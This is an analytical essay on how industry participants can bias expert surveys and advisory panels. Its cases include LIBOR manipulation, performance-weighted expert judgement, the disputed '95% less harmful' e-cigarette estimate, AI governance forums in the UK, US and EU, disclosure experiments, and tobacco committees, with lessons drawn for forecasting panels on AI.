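Trimming limited the damage one bank could do alone. In the example, a submission of 0% would have had the same effect as one of 4.90%, but without trimming it would have lowered the rate by 32 basis points. Several banks acting together could do more. If the four banks at 5.09% to 5.12% all submitted 4.90%, the rate would fall by four basis points, and a fifth bank that joined them would have its false figure included in the average.

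Each member of a larger panel has less influence on the average, which makes cooperation more attractive. EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro, had at least 40 banks, and its organisers dropped the highest and lowest 15% of estimates. On a 40-bank panel, a bank whose estimate was not dropped could move the rate by only one twenty-eighth of the change in its estimate. Barclays traders made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks, and 56 of them concerned EURIBOR.

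The Wheatley Review, which the government commissioned from the FSA's Martin Wheatley after the Barclays case, considered replacing the trimmed mean with a median. Some respondents liked the idea because outliers have little effect on a median, but the review rejected it, arguing that a single bank could move a median more easily. In the 16-bank example, a bank that lowers its estimate from 5.09% to 5.08% lowers the median by half a basis point, but the trimmed mean by only an eighth of one. A median protects a large survey well against extreme answers, but in a small panel where tiny changes are worth money, a trimmed mean is less affected by small adjustments to an answer.

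Banks also had a reason to misreport that was unrelated to trading profits. The organisers published every bank's estimates each day, and during the financial crisis journalists took a high estimate as a sign that a bank was in trouble. Barclays managers told their submitters to submit lower estimates, believing that other banks were already doing so. In its internal audit, the FSA called this "lowballing" to distinguish it from manipulation for profit. Estimates bunched around the fourth-lowest, the edge of the trim, where a bank could look healthy without standing out, and a law review article, *The LIBOR Manipulation Scandal*, treats this bunching as evidence of manipulation.

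Publishing individual answers lets outsiders check them, but it also gives respondents a reason to choose answers that make them look good. The Wheatley Review of LIBOR therefore recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's submissions. An AI panel that published each company's rating of its own models on the day it was given would encourage companies to understate their models' dangers.

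In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million, reduced from £85 million because the bank settled early. It was then the FSA's largest fine. Including US penalties, the total was $452 million, according to domain-b's *Barclays fined $452 million for Libor, Euribor manipulations* (2012). Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009, and its compliance department had mishandled three internal warnings in 2007 and 2008. Investigations of other panel banks followed.

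The government accepted the review's recommendations in full. Submitting an estimate became a regulated activity, and banks had to support their estimates with records of real transactions. The review also recommended abolishing the rate for currencies and loan lengths with too few transactions to check the estimates against. These reforms kept the survey going for only a few years. The FCA, the FSA's successor, later got the 20 remaining panel banks to agree to keep submitting until the end of 2021 while markets moved to other benchmarks. The main replacements, SOFR for the dollar and SONIA for the pound, are calculated from records of actual overnight loans and don't require anyone's opinion.

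Organisers of AI surveys could likewise rely on company records for questions about the present. They will still need opinions to forecast 2030, because no transactions from that year exist yet.

### Weighting experts by past accuracy

A more ambitious response is to find out who judges well and give those people more weight. The best-known way of doing this is the classical method of Roger Cooke, a Dutch-based mathematician. Experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows and they don't. For each one they give a range of values with stated probabilities, and the organiser scores them on two things. Calibration measures whether the truth falls inside their ranges as often as they said it would. Information measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is

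weight ∝ calibration × information

and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight at all.

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions with ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time. For the first expert, one true value falls below her range, and the other nine fall inside, split four to five around her median estimates. Her calibration score is 0.68. For the second, three true values fall below his ranges and two above, and the other five split three to two around his median estimates. His score is 0.014. Even if his ranges were narrow enough to give him twice her information score, her answers would get about 24 times as much weight as his.

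Weighting people by how well they answer seed questions is appealing for elicitations with industry participants, because the organiser doesn't have to guess who is biased. Anyone whose stake distorts their answers to those questions loses influence, and company staff who know more gain it.

But ten questions are too few to reliably tell better experts from worse ones. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The evidence that the method beats a simple average is also mixed. Some earlier comparisons found that its results were more informative but less well calibrated than those from equal weights, while others found that the two performed about equally.

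In 2019, Williams and colleagues compared three ways of combining expert judgements while helping to plan a clinical trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. They used Cooke's weights, equal weights and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which the experts meet and agree on a single answer. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. One elicitation is thin evidence, but SHELF also deals with vested interests in a way that Delphi studies don't. Experts declare these at the start, give their own judgements and discuss them. They then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. An AI company's employee might find it easier to accept a figure on those terms than to give up her own.

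Performance weights are harder to justify for long-range questions about AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can have a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, because it has not arrived. Someone who forecasts next year's AI test scores well may be poor at judging when AI will transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which the experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

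A participant with a stake could also answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then exaggerate on the 2050 question, which nobody can check. The high weight would increase the effect of the exaggeration, because *s* in the formula *s* × *d* is now the participant's share of the total weight. If one member of a ten-person panel scored like the better expert above and the other nine scored like the worse one, she would hold 73% of the weight. Adding 20 points to her answer would then raise the group's mean by nearly 15 points, compared with two under equal weights.

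Seed questions could mislead even if everyone answers them honestly. Company staff may do well on questions about next year's models because they have already used them. That is a good reason to give them more weight on similar questions, but it is little evidence of good judgement about unemployment or their employer's safety record. AI has also improved faster than most of LEAP's panel expected, so seed questions from the past two years would give the most weight to whoever expected the fastest progress. If progress slowed, those weights would favour less accurate forecasters.

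Organisers could use performance weights for short-term questions that resemble the seed questions, and publish the equal-weighted result as well. For questions about 2050 or catastrophe, where no score exists, equal weights at least keep each participant's influence known and small.

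## Advisory workshops and the use of their conclusions in policy

Members of an advisory workshop often talk until they agree on one figure, so they may not need an aggregation rule. Officials then quote the figure, usually without the discussion behind it. In August 2015 Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, announced that e-cigarettes were around 95% less harmful than smoking. The figure came from a two-day meeting of about a dozen people, three of whom declared that they had worked for companies selling e-cigarettes or treatments for tobacco dependence.

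### How the panel scored e-cigarettes

The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which the British psychiatrist David Nutt founded in 2010, chose the experts and brought them to London in July 2013. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes their method, multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which splits a broad question into narrow ones, scores every option on each, and adds up the weighted scores.

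The group agreed on 12 products, including cigarettes, pipes, nicotine patches and e-cigarettes, and on 14 kinds of harm. Seven affect users, such as death, illness and dependence, and seven affect everyone else, such as second-hand smoke, smuggling and the cost of health care. For each kind of harm, members gave the worst product 100 and used zero for no harm, so a score of 50 meant half as harmful as the worst. They judged average harm worldwide.

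Two scales that both run from 0 to 100 can cover very different amounts of harm, just as a rise from 0 to 100 degrees is smaller in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. To make the scales comparable, the group considered how big the gap was between the most and least harmful products on each one, and how much that gap mattered. Illness caused directly by the product got the highest weight among the harms to users, and economic cost got the highest among the harms to others. Members judged that economic cost mattered 70% as much as illness, so they multiplied all seven weights for harms to others by 0.7. A computer program then rescaled the 14 weights to add up to 100, of which harms to users accounted for 67 and harms to others for 33.

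Cigarettes scored 99.6 out of 100, small cigars 67, pipes 22 and water pipes 14. Snus, a Scandinavian oral tobacco, scored 5, e-cigarettes scored 4, and patches, gum and similar products scored about 2.

A score of 4 would suggest "96% less harmful". *Harms of nicotine-containing products*, from the committee now called DrugScience, quotes Public Health England's explanation that e-cigarettes had 4% of the harm of cigarettes overall but 5% of the harm to users. The two figures are consistent because harms to users carry 67 of the 100 points, and 5% of 67 is about 3.4 points, which leaves about 0.6 of a point for harms to others.

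The relative weight given to harm to users and harm to others hardly affected the result. E-cigarettes scored about 5% as high as cigarettes on harm to users and about 2% as high on harm to others, so the combined figure had to fall between 2% and 5%. If the group had decided that economic cost mattered as much as illness, the total would have dropped only from 4 to about 3.7. The scores mattered much more. If members had scored e-cigarettes twice as high on harm to users, the headline would have been "90% less harmful".

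Those scores had little evidence behind them. Nutt and colleagues acknowledged a "lack of hard evidence" on most of the harms of most of the products, and wrote that understanding of the hazards of e-cigarettes was at a very early stage. E-cigarettes had been on sale since 2006, so few people could have used them for more than seven years when the panel met. Many of the diseases that smoking causes take decades to appear.

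### Money and declared interests

Euroswiss Health funded the study, and LIAF, an Italian anti-smoking league, supported it. Nutt and colleagues state that the sponsor had no role in the scoring or writing and did not attend.

Karl Fagerström had consulted for most companies with an interest in treatments for tobacco dependence. Jonathan Foulds had consulted for makers of stop-smoking products, such as Pfizer and GSK, and had a research grant from Pfizer. Riccardo Polosa had consulted for Pfizer and for Arbi Group, an e-cigarette distributor. The journal's editors added a note that Fagerström also had connections with Nicoventures, an e-cigarette company associated with British American Tobacco. They published the paper anyway, partly because regulators were discussing whether to treat e-cigarettes as a new form of nicotine replacement.

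These interests partly conflicted. Drug companies sell patches and gum that compete with e-cigarettes, so a consultant to Pfizer might want e-cigarettes to look worse. The panel did score patches and gum as about half as harmful as e-cigarettes. But the makers of all these products benefit from the idea that nicotine is fairly safe without smoke, and an e-cigarette distributor is better off with a harm score of 4 than one of 20.

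Nobody can work out how much a member's stake affected the scores. Averaging separate scores would have limited any one person's influence, but the members agreed on each score together, so a persuasive member could have changed a score a lot or not at all. The paper gives the agreed scores, which don't show who argued for what.

Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking*, argued that their procedure made it impossible for one biased participant to have meaningful influence. The facilitator asked members to support their judgements with studies, data or experience, and people of different persuasions challenged one another. The group also tried other scores and weights, which barely changed the results. These safeguards help against one stubborn participant, but they are weaker against an assumption that most of the group shares, and they can't show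 how a different dozen experts would have scored the same products.

The committee had no formal criterion for recruiting the experts, which Nutt and colleagues listed as a possible weakness. They wrote in 2016 that they had chosen people for their publications, experience and professional standing. Those are reasonable grounds, but they leave the organisers free to choose among many qualified people.

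### How the caveats disappeared

Public Health England commissioned Ann McNeill of King's College London and Peter Hajek of Queen Mary University of London to review the evidence on e-cigarettes. Their review cited two 2014 documents for the 95% estimate: the workshop paper and a briefing for a parliamentary group on pharmacy. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Did Public Health England get it right over e-cigarettes?*, the briefing had cited the workshop paper, so both references seem to rest on one meeting.

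Public Health England publicised the estimate in a press release, *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review*. The release did not mention a workshop, so a journalist reading it would have assumed that the number came from medical studies. Vapourholics, an Australian vaping business, later used the figure in its *Submission No. 15*, which asked the Northern Territory's parliament not to regulate e-cigarettes as tobacco.

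| Who used the figure | Wording | Caveat lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nutt and colleagues | 4% of the maximum harm | |
| McNeill and Hajek | "around 95% safer" | Little hard evidence, and no formal way of choosing the experts |
| Public Health England's press office | "around 95% less harmful" | A workshop produced the estimate |
| The BBC | "95% less harmful" | The figure is approximate |
| Vapourholics | "at least 95% less harmful" | The true reduction could be smaller |

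The agency also applied the panel's estimate of average harm across all countries to English smokers. Some of those countries had few controls on what goes into e-cigarettes, so the estimate may have made e-cigarettes look slightly worse than they were in England.

Commercial interests can't explain all this, because neither the agency nor the two reviewers worked for a nicotine company. According to the agency's press release, the share of people who thought e-cigarettes were at least as harmful as cigarettes had risen from 8.1% in 2013 to 22.1% in 2015, and officials worried that this belief was stopping smokers from switching. Every caveat would have weakened the message. Officials who want to persuade the public have a reason to drop caveats even when nobody is paying them to, so an industry that likes the result doesn't need to intervene.

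### The criticism and the replies

*The Lancet* criticized the announcement within days in an editorial, which SEATCA, a Southeast Asian tobacco control alliance, reproduced in its post *E-cigarettes*. The editorial said the agency had built its main message on an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation" and left out the caveats that Nutt and colleagues had published. It also drew attention to the interests of Polosa, who was chief scientific adviser to LIAF, one of the study's supporters.

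The editorial exaggerated in places too. It described the panel as having no prespecified expertise in tobacco control, but Nutt and colleagues had admitted only that they had no formal criterion for recruiting members. In their reply, they wrote that the members had published more than 300 papers relevant to nicotine and tobacco harm. The editorial also presented the journal editors' note as a warning to readers, although the editors had written it mainly to explain why they accepted the paper.

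The public health researchers Martin McKee and Simon Capewell wrote in *The BMJ* that health officials needed advice free from any suspicion of influence by vested interests. In *Ann McNeill and colleagues reply to Martin McKee and Simon Capewell*, McNeill, Brose and colleagues (2015) called this offensive. They wrote that they had never taken money from the tobacco or e-cigarette industries and that their critics were not experts in the field.

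Public Health England told The Grocer, a trade magazine, that the alleged conflict concerned only one of the 185 reports in the review, in which three of 11 panellists had declared a financial interest. These were fair answers to a charge that industry had bought the review, but they didn't address the narrower complaint, because that report had supplied the headline.

Public Health England also changed its justification for the estimate. Nine days after first publishing the review, it added a note by its authors on the evidence behind the estimate. In September it argued on chemical grounds, in the blog post *E-cigarettes* (2015), that most of the harmful constituents of smoke are absent from e-cigarette vapour and that the rest are mostly below 5% of their level in smoke, often as low as a hundredth or a thousandth. By 2018 the agency's updated review gave the same reason for a relative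 risk of "no more than 5%", according to Hopkinson's *Making sense of e-cigarettes* (2018).

This is better evidence than expert judgement because a laboratory can check it, but it does not measure disease. A person who inhales 5% as much of a poison runs 5% of the risk only if harm rises in proportion to the dose. The phrase "no more than" also turned the workshop's central estimate into an upper limit, which the panel had not claimed.

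Nutt and colleagues defended the original scores in 2016. They argued that the lack of evidence of serious harm, after ten years and millions of sales, was itself evidence, and that tests of users' bodies for early signs of damage were broadly reassuring. They said the scores were expert judgements, not opinions, and explained how they had reasoned where data were thin. For example, they scored cigarettes low for overdose deaths because smoking hardly ever causes them, and e-cigarettes higher because someone could swallow the nicotine liquid. A panel biased towards e-cigarettes probably would not have scored them this way. However, ten years without evidence of serious harm is much stronger evidence against fast-acting harms than against cancer.

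In 2020 Thomas Eissenberg and five colleagues argued in the *American Journal of Public Health* that the estimate was no longer valid. They pointed out that devices and liquids had changed since 2013, that evidence of possible harm had accumulated, and that e-cigarette users were more likely to smoke later. They called the estimate a "factoid", meaning unreliable information that people repeat until they accept it as fact. They did not discuss the panel's conflicts of interest. Stanton Glantz, a long-standing critic of the tobacco industry, quoted the "factoid" description in *The e-cig emperor is naked* (2020) but thought they had been too gentle.

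### Whether the figure was wrong

*No, vapes aren't 95% less harmful than cigarettes*, published in The Conversation in 2023, went further and called the figure wrong. It showed that the figure had a weak basis, but that doesn't make the figure false, because a panel's guess can be accurate.

Later evidence supports the direction of the estimate. In an update for the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (2022), the English body that took over this work, researchers concluded that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking in the short and medium term, but warned that few studies lasted more than 12 months. Our World in Data's *While vaping is not risk-free, it is less harmful than tobacco* (2025) argues that the earliest users have now been vaping for about two decades, so signs of long-term harm close to that of tobacco should have appeared. Even Eissenberg and colleagues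 accepted that people who only vape are unlikely to die of lung cancer caused by two important groups of chemicals in smoke, which vapour largely lacks.

None of this establishes the 95% figure. A "small fraction" could be 3% or 15%. Switching makes sense for a smoker at either figure, but the exact number matters much more for someone who has never smoked. Public Health England estimates that smoking kills one in two lifelong smokers. If lifelong vapers faced 5% of that risk, one in 40 would die of it, and at 15% about one in 13 would. An official deciding how strictly to keep e-cigarettes away from teenagers should therefore have known that the number was an estimate by 12 people.

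The simple message didn't even persuade its audience. In April 2015, 35% of smokers in England thought vaping was less harmful than smoking. Ten years later, according to Our World in Data, only 12% did. Newspaper scares probably contributed more to this decline than the dispute over the workshop, but an agency that overstates its evidence is easier to criticize.

It is also impossible to say whether the panel's interests biased the score. Nobody knows whether the true harm was higher than 5%, as bias would imply, or whether a panel without those interests would have scored e-cigarettes differently, as capture would imply. The organisers could have tested for capture cheaply by asking a second panel, with no nicotine industry ties, to score the same products.

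### Why meetings are more exposed than surveys

In 2017 and 2018, a year or two after the dispute, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry into e-cigarettes, many of which were by then made by tobacco companies. For *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons*, Hawkins (2024) studied the inquiry's records and interviewed four of the 16 MPs and staff involved. The inquiry was closer to a hearing than a workshop, but both depend on who takes part.

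Five of the 25 people who gave evidence in person came from the tobacco industry, four from companies and one from a trade association. They had more influence than their numbers suggest, because the people Hawkins interviewed agreed that spoken evidence carries extra weight. The committee's report referred to the 25 witnesses 47 times and to 102 written submissions 53 times, so on average it referred to a witness about three and a half times as often as to a submission. Unlike survey respondents, witnesses can also give live demonstrations. Polosa, by then a witness, held up pieces of burnt toast to make a point about toxicity, and the room reacted audibly.

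The committee's small travel budget also affected who could attend. One interviewee recalled that academics tended to come from London, Oxford and Cambridge, while tobacco companies would come "at the drop of a hat". Two of the three witnesses based overseas were from the tobacco industry. No public health researcher appeared in person to argue for caution, although some in Britain had sent written evidence.

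The clearest sign of influence was that an argument between the companies took up part of the inquiry's time. Some sold devices that heat tobacco, others sold e-cigarettes, and they disagreed over which was better. One interviewee thought this had left less room in the report for flavourings and their appeal to young people, which turned out to be a serious problem. This is one person's recollection from four years later, but companies could influence a report this way without lying, and comparing their answers with other people's would not reveal it.

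A survey limits all of these routes, because everyone gets the same questions and no one can use up the time set aside for a subject. Workshop members usually know one another's names and employers. That helps them discount a self-interested argument, but it also makes it harder for a company's employee to concede a point their employer would dislike. For *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) interviewed people who had helped write guidance on AI-generated media, and several others declined to be interviewed because of constraints from their employers. Such constraints may also have kept them from speaking freely in the meetings.

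### The UK's scenarios and the US Senate's forums

Governments have used advisory workshops on AI since at least 2018. The evidence that companies changed the results varies widely between workshops and is weakest for private ones.

In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It consulted people from companies, universities and civil society. The scenarios differed in how capable AI became, who controlled it, how safe it was, how widely people used it and how well countries cooperated. In one, AI disappoints its backers, an awkward outcome for companies raising money. LEAP's organisers left that outcome out of the scenarios they wrote two years later. The office did not ask participants to forecast which scenario would happen, so optimists could not inflate a probability. Participants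 could still have influenced which dangers the scenarios described, but there is no sign that any company did.

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, invited more than 150 people to nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in public spending on AI outside defence and left most questions of regulation to Senate committees.

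AI companies would welcome both parts, which made critics suspicious. But the $32 billion target came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, years before the forums. If industry influenced the figure, it did so through the commission, which Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired. The forums may have made senators more willing to adopt the target, but the meetings were closed, so outsiders cannot compare what companies asked for with what senators had planned.

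*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six open hearings on AI held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and that they used shared stories about technological progress to support some kinds of regulation and to present others as infeasible or even anti-American.

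Her study shows which arguments senators heard most, but doesn't show that they changed a bill. Leach also starts from the view that AI models only copy patterns and that companies exaggerate what the models can do. Some of the testimony she treats as industry narrative may have been accurate, given how often forecasts of AI's abilities have since proved too low. Not all witnesses from the industry defend it, either. Those at the last of the six hearings, on insiders' perspectives, included critics of the companies such as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member.

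### The EU's expert group and its red lines

The best direct testimony about a change that favored companies comes from the European Union. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, including members from companies, universities and civil society. The group, chaired by former Nokia president Pekka Ala-Pietilä, published ethics guidelines in April 2019.

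Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that month that he had helped draw up a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, the chair asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and then many industry representatives and members who wanted a more positive document insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. The published guidelines listed the same kinds of use as "critical concerns".

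This is stronger evidence than suspicion alone, because a participant described what changed and who asked for it. But it is one side's account of a negotiation, and he had lost the argument and thought the group had too few ethicists (he counted four). He also said that members from outside industry supported the softer wording, so the change might have happened without the companies.

The guidelines' softer wording on social scoring did not last. In June 2019 the group that wrote them recommended that governments ban the mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, prohibits social scoring. The Act doesn't restrict autonomous weapons, because it doesn't cover military uses. Capture means a lasting shift, and the wording of the guidelines alone doesn't establish one.

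### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The AI Act also places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice sets out how to meet those duties. Drafting began in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, in four working groups with independent chairs, so companies that build such models were a tiny share of the total. But the Commission arranged separate workshops where those companies met the chairs.

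In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, objected that AI model providers had privileged access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Most other participants had to comment in writing or in large online meetings. Article 56 of the AI Act gave the Commission a legal basis for this difference. It allows the AI Office to invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". The providers would also have to carry out the code's requirements. Neither point explains why others could not have attended the providers' workshops as observers.

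The second draft required every provider of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third, in March 2025, moved that risk to a list of additional risks to consider, which suited the companies. The final code, published that July, requires providers to assess four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

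Companies had lobbied for a narrower code, so the timing fits the critics' explanation. But the chairs could also have reached the shorter list by reading the Act strictly, because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate. Dated records of what each company asked for would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Private workshops cause trouble even when nothing improper happens in them, because outsiders don't have these records.

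### What companies bring to the room

Companies had useful knowledge to contribute in each of these exercises. Tobacco firms knew how to produce nicotine at scale, and MPs who wanted to regulate the devices needed to know how they worked. One MP or staff member told Hawkins that a committee should hear such arguments without being naïve about the interests behind them.

The case for including industry participants is stronger for AI, because only the companies can describe how they train and test their unreleased models. Leibowicz studied two projects she had worked on at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation founded by Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM. Ten of the participating institutions were companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. She notes that many civil society groups seek company partners because this improves the technical quality of their work,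 though others are frustrated by the Partnership's closeness to industry.

Taking part can also make a company more likely to accept the result, which matters when a code is voluntary. The evidence from the EU's code is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in the summer of 2025, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

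## Rules on disclosure, exclusion and limited roles

Organisers who want a company's knowledge without its influence can make participants declare their interests, keep some people off the panel, or let company staff speak but not vote. Governments and researchers have tried all three, mostly in medicine and tobacco control, and in a few cases someone measured the results.

### What happens when advisers disclose

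Disclosure takes little effort, and in theory it lets listeners discount advice from people with a stake. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether it does in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. At Carnegie Mellon University, 147 students took part as advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from a metre away. The advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

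All the estimators earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. The other two groups earned more when their estimator guessed high. In one of those two groups, estimators saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What earned the adviser more | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion | Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate |
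|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

When the note revealed advisers' conflict of interest, they exaggerated about twice as much as advisers whose conflict stayed hidden. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In the model of misreporting, where an expert exaggerates by *b*/(2*k*), less guilt means a lower *k*, the penalty for an inaccurate answer. Halving *k* would double the exaggeration, roughly the increase observed.

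Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, so estimators had to subtract $4 more to end up no worse off. Cain and colleagues found that people generally do not discount biased advice enough. Cain's dissertation describes another experiment, in which 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The suggestions still strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

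Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sunita Sah, who studies advice and conflicts of interest, repeated the work in 2019. FORRT counts the repeat as a success in its online atlas of replications. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but Sah found little or no sign that disclosure changed how people used the advice they received.

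*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews other experiments in which disclosure instead reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when listeners learned the true answers and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found it when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it in medical settings with a strong norm of putting patients first.

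Cain and Banker reply that the lies in these experiments were unrealistically easy to catch. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value to within a narrow range, and many advisers gave advice outside it, so everyone could see who had lied once the answer was revealed. An adviser who knows only that a jar holds between $10 and $30 can suggest $24 and still claim it was an honest estimate. Cain is defending his own finding, but this difference in how easily lies can be caught explains most of the disagreement between the experiments.

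A company employee who discloses her employer and then predicts AI systems' test scores for next year will soon look foolish if she exaggerates, but if she predicts economic growth in 2050, nobody can show that she was insincere. Disclosure is therefore most likely to restrain company staff on short-term questions, where surveys have found little difference between employers anyway.

In a workshop, disclosure can also pressure the listener. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people followed advice they distrusted, because rejecting it would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could ignore the advice privately. An official who has just heard a company scientist declare her shares may hesitate to contradict her in the discussion, so members should score options in private afterwards.

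All these experiments tested what happens when the person receiving advice learns about a conflict of interest. A survey organiser can instead collect employers, shareholdings and consultancy work confidentially and use them only to compare groups. The respondent then has no reason to exaggerate to offset a listener's scepticism, though answering the questions might still make her feel that she has done her duty. Confidential disclosure also removes the hardest step, because readers no longer have to guess the size of a bias.

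### What people leave out

Disclosure fails when people omit their ties, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the norms for declaring company money in technology research as lenient. In 2024, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the seventeen had company roles that the article did not mention. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded one or more of World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which AI regulation might affect.

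In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had affiliations besides the universities listed, without giving names. People in the field would have known most of these roles already, but a legislator's assistant skimming the article would have seen a list of professors. Casper and colleagues were arguing for earlier regulation, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses on the other side, but their point about disclosure would hold whichever side was right about the evidence.

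People tend to disclose what a disclosure rule lists. In January 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring its outside advisers on drugs to state the type and value of each financial interest, and whether it was in the company seeking approval or in a competitor. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, found that compliance was soon close to 100%. The rule did not require the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that included it fell from 54% to 1%. The number of advisers who stepped aside barely changed. An AI panel that asked members only for their "current employer" would probably get complete answers but not learn about shares they hold in a previous employer.

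### Cigarette committees with and without the companies

Canada and the United States took opposite approaches when they asked experts whether cigarettes could be made less harmful. Canada gave the tobacco industry seats on committees it set up in 1996 and 1998. Three of the ten members in 1996 worked for R.J. Reynolds or Imperial Tobacco, and company scientists also sat on the second committee. Both reports printed the industry members' dissent directly under the majority's conclusions. In a preface, the chair, Bill Rickert, reported "major disagreement" over whether nicotine was addictive, years after the US Surgeon General concluded that it was.

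In 1999 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, how to judge products marketed as less harmful than ordinary cigarettes. The institute chose a committee of 12 experts and allowed no company staff on it. The committee's report, *Clearing the Smoke*, came out in 2001.

Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the … Institute of Medicine Report*, used about 1,000 industry documents made public through lawsuits to reconstruct what the companies did meanwhile. In November 1999 lawyers for Philip Morris telephoned the study's director and learned that companies could present evidence. They also learned that the conflict rules did not cover the draft's peer reviewers. One of the institute's eventual reviewers was a lawyer from a firm that represented the tobacco industry.

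Philip Morris hired lobbyists, who suggested two ways to reach the committee. The company could approach it through existing contacts, or have a respected scientific organisation set up a parallel panel, which would work with the company's scientists and later introduce them to the committee. The company's lawyers compiled reports on every committee member, including who had funded their work. When Philip Morris wrote to offer its expertise, it cited the Canadian committees as a precedent.

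The institute then invited the companies to speak to a working group and sent them 12 questions. Philip Morris's lawyers and executives reviewed its six scientists' presentations. One speaker used research by a long-standing industry consultant to suggest that low-tar cigarettes might reduce lung cancer. When the working group asked for the study, the company did not send it because the paper might change considerably if the journal rejected it, which the journal later did.

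| Issue | What the companies argued | What *Clearing the Smoke* concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a safe level of exposure? | Thresholds probably exist for many of the processes involved | No evidence supports a threshold |
| Who should approve claims of reduced harm? | Laboratory tests first, with most studies of smokers after sale | A similar sequence of tests, but a regulator must approve every claim |
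| Should new ordinary cigarettes need approval? | No, if they do not increase the hazard | No, if the maker certifies that they should not increase the risk |

The Philip Morris vice president who handled relations with the federal government wrote that the report's principles "appear to track so well with our position". Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents cannot show cause and effect, and that the committee might have reached the same conclusions without the companies. Philip Morris at first opposed one principle, which would let a regulator set standards for all tobacco products, but later accepted it. A company that expects regulation will be pleased with many possible reports, so its satisfaction is weak evidence that it shaped this one.

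Stronger evidence of intent is that Philip Morris invited nine of the committee's members to apply for grants from its new research programme in the months before publication. One of them, the pathologist Adi Gazdar, planned to apply until the president of his university stopped him. Gazdar later joined the programme's scientific advisory board. The exclusion rule covered only what members had earned before they joined, so it could not stop a company from offering them money while they were still working on the committee.

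The companies' arguments still reached the American committee after the companies were excluded, but they were harder to see. A reader of the Canadian reports could tell which conclusions the industry rejected and who had rejected them. However, those reports also presented a fringe opinion about nicotine next to the accepted one, as if the two were comparable. Disclosure in Canada was also incomplete, as Tan and colleagues identify one member as an industry consultant who had not disclosed that role. Rickert's laboratory company signed a two-year, $950,000 contract with Philip Morris within about a year of the tobacco company proposing him for the American committee.

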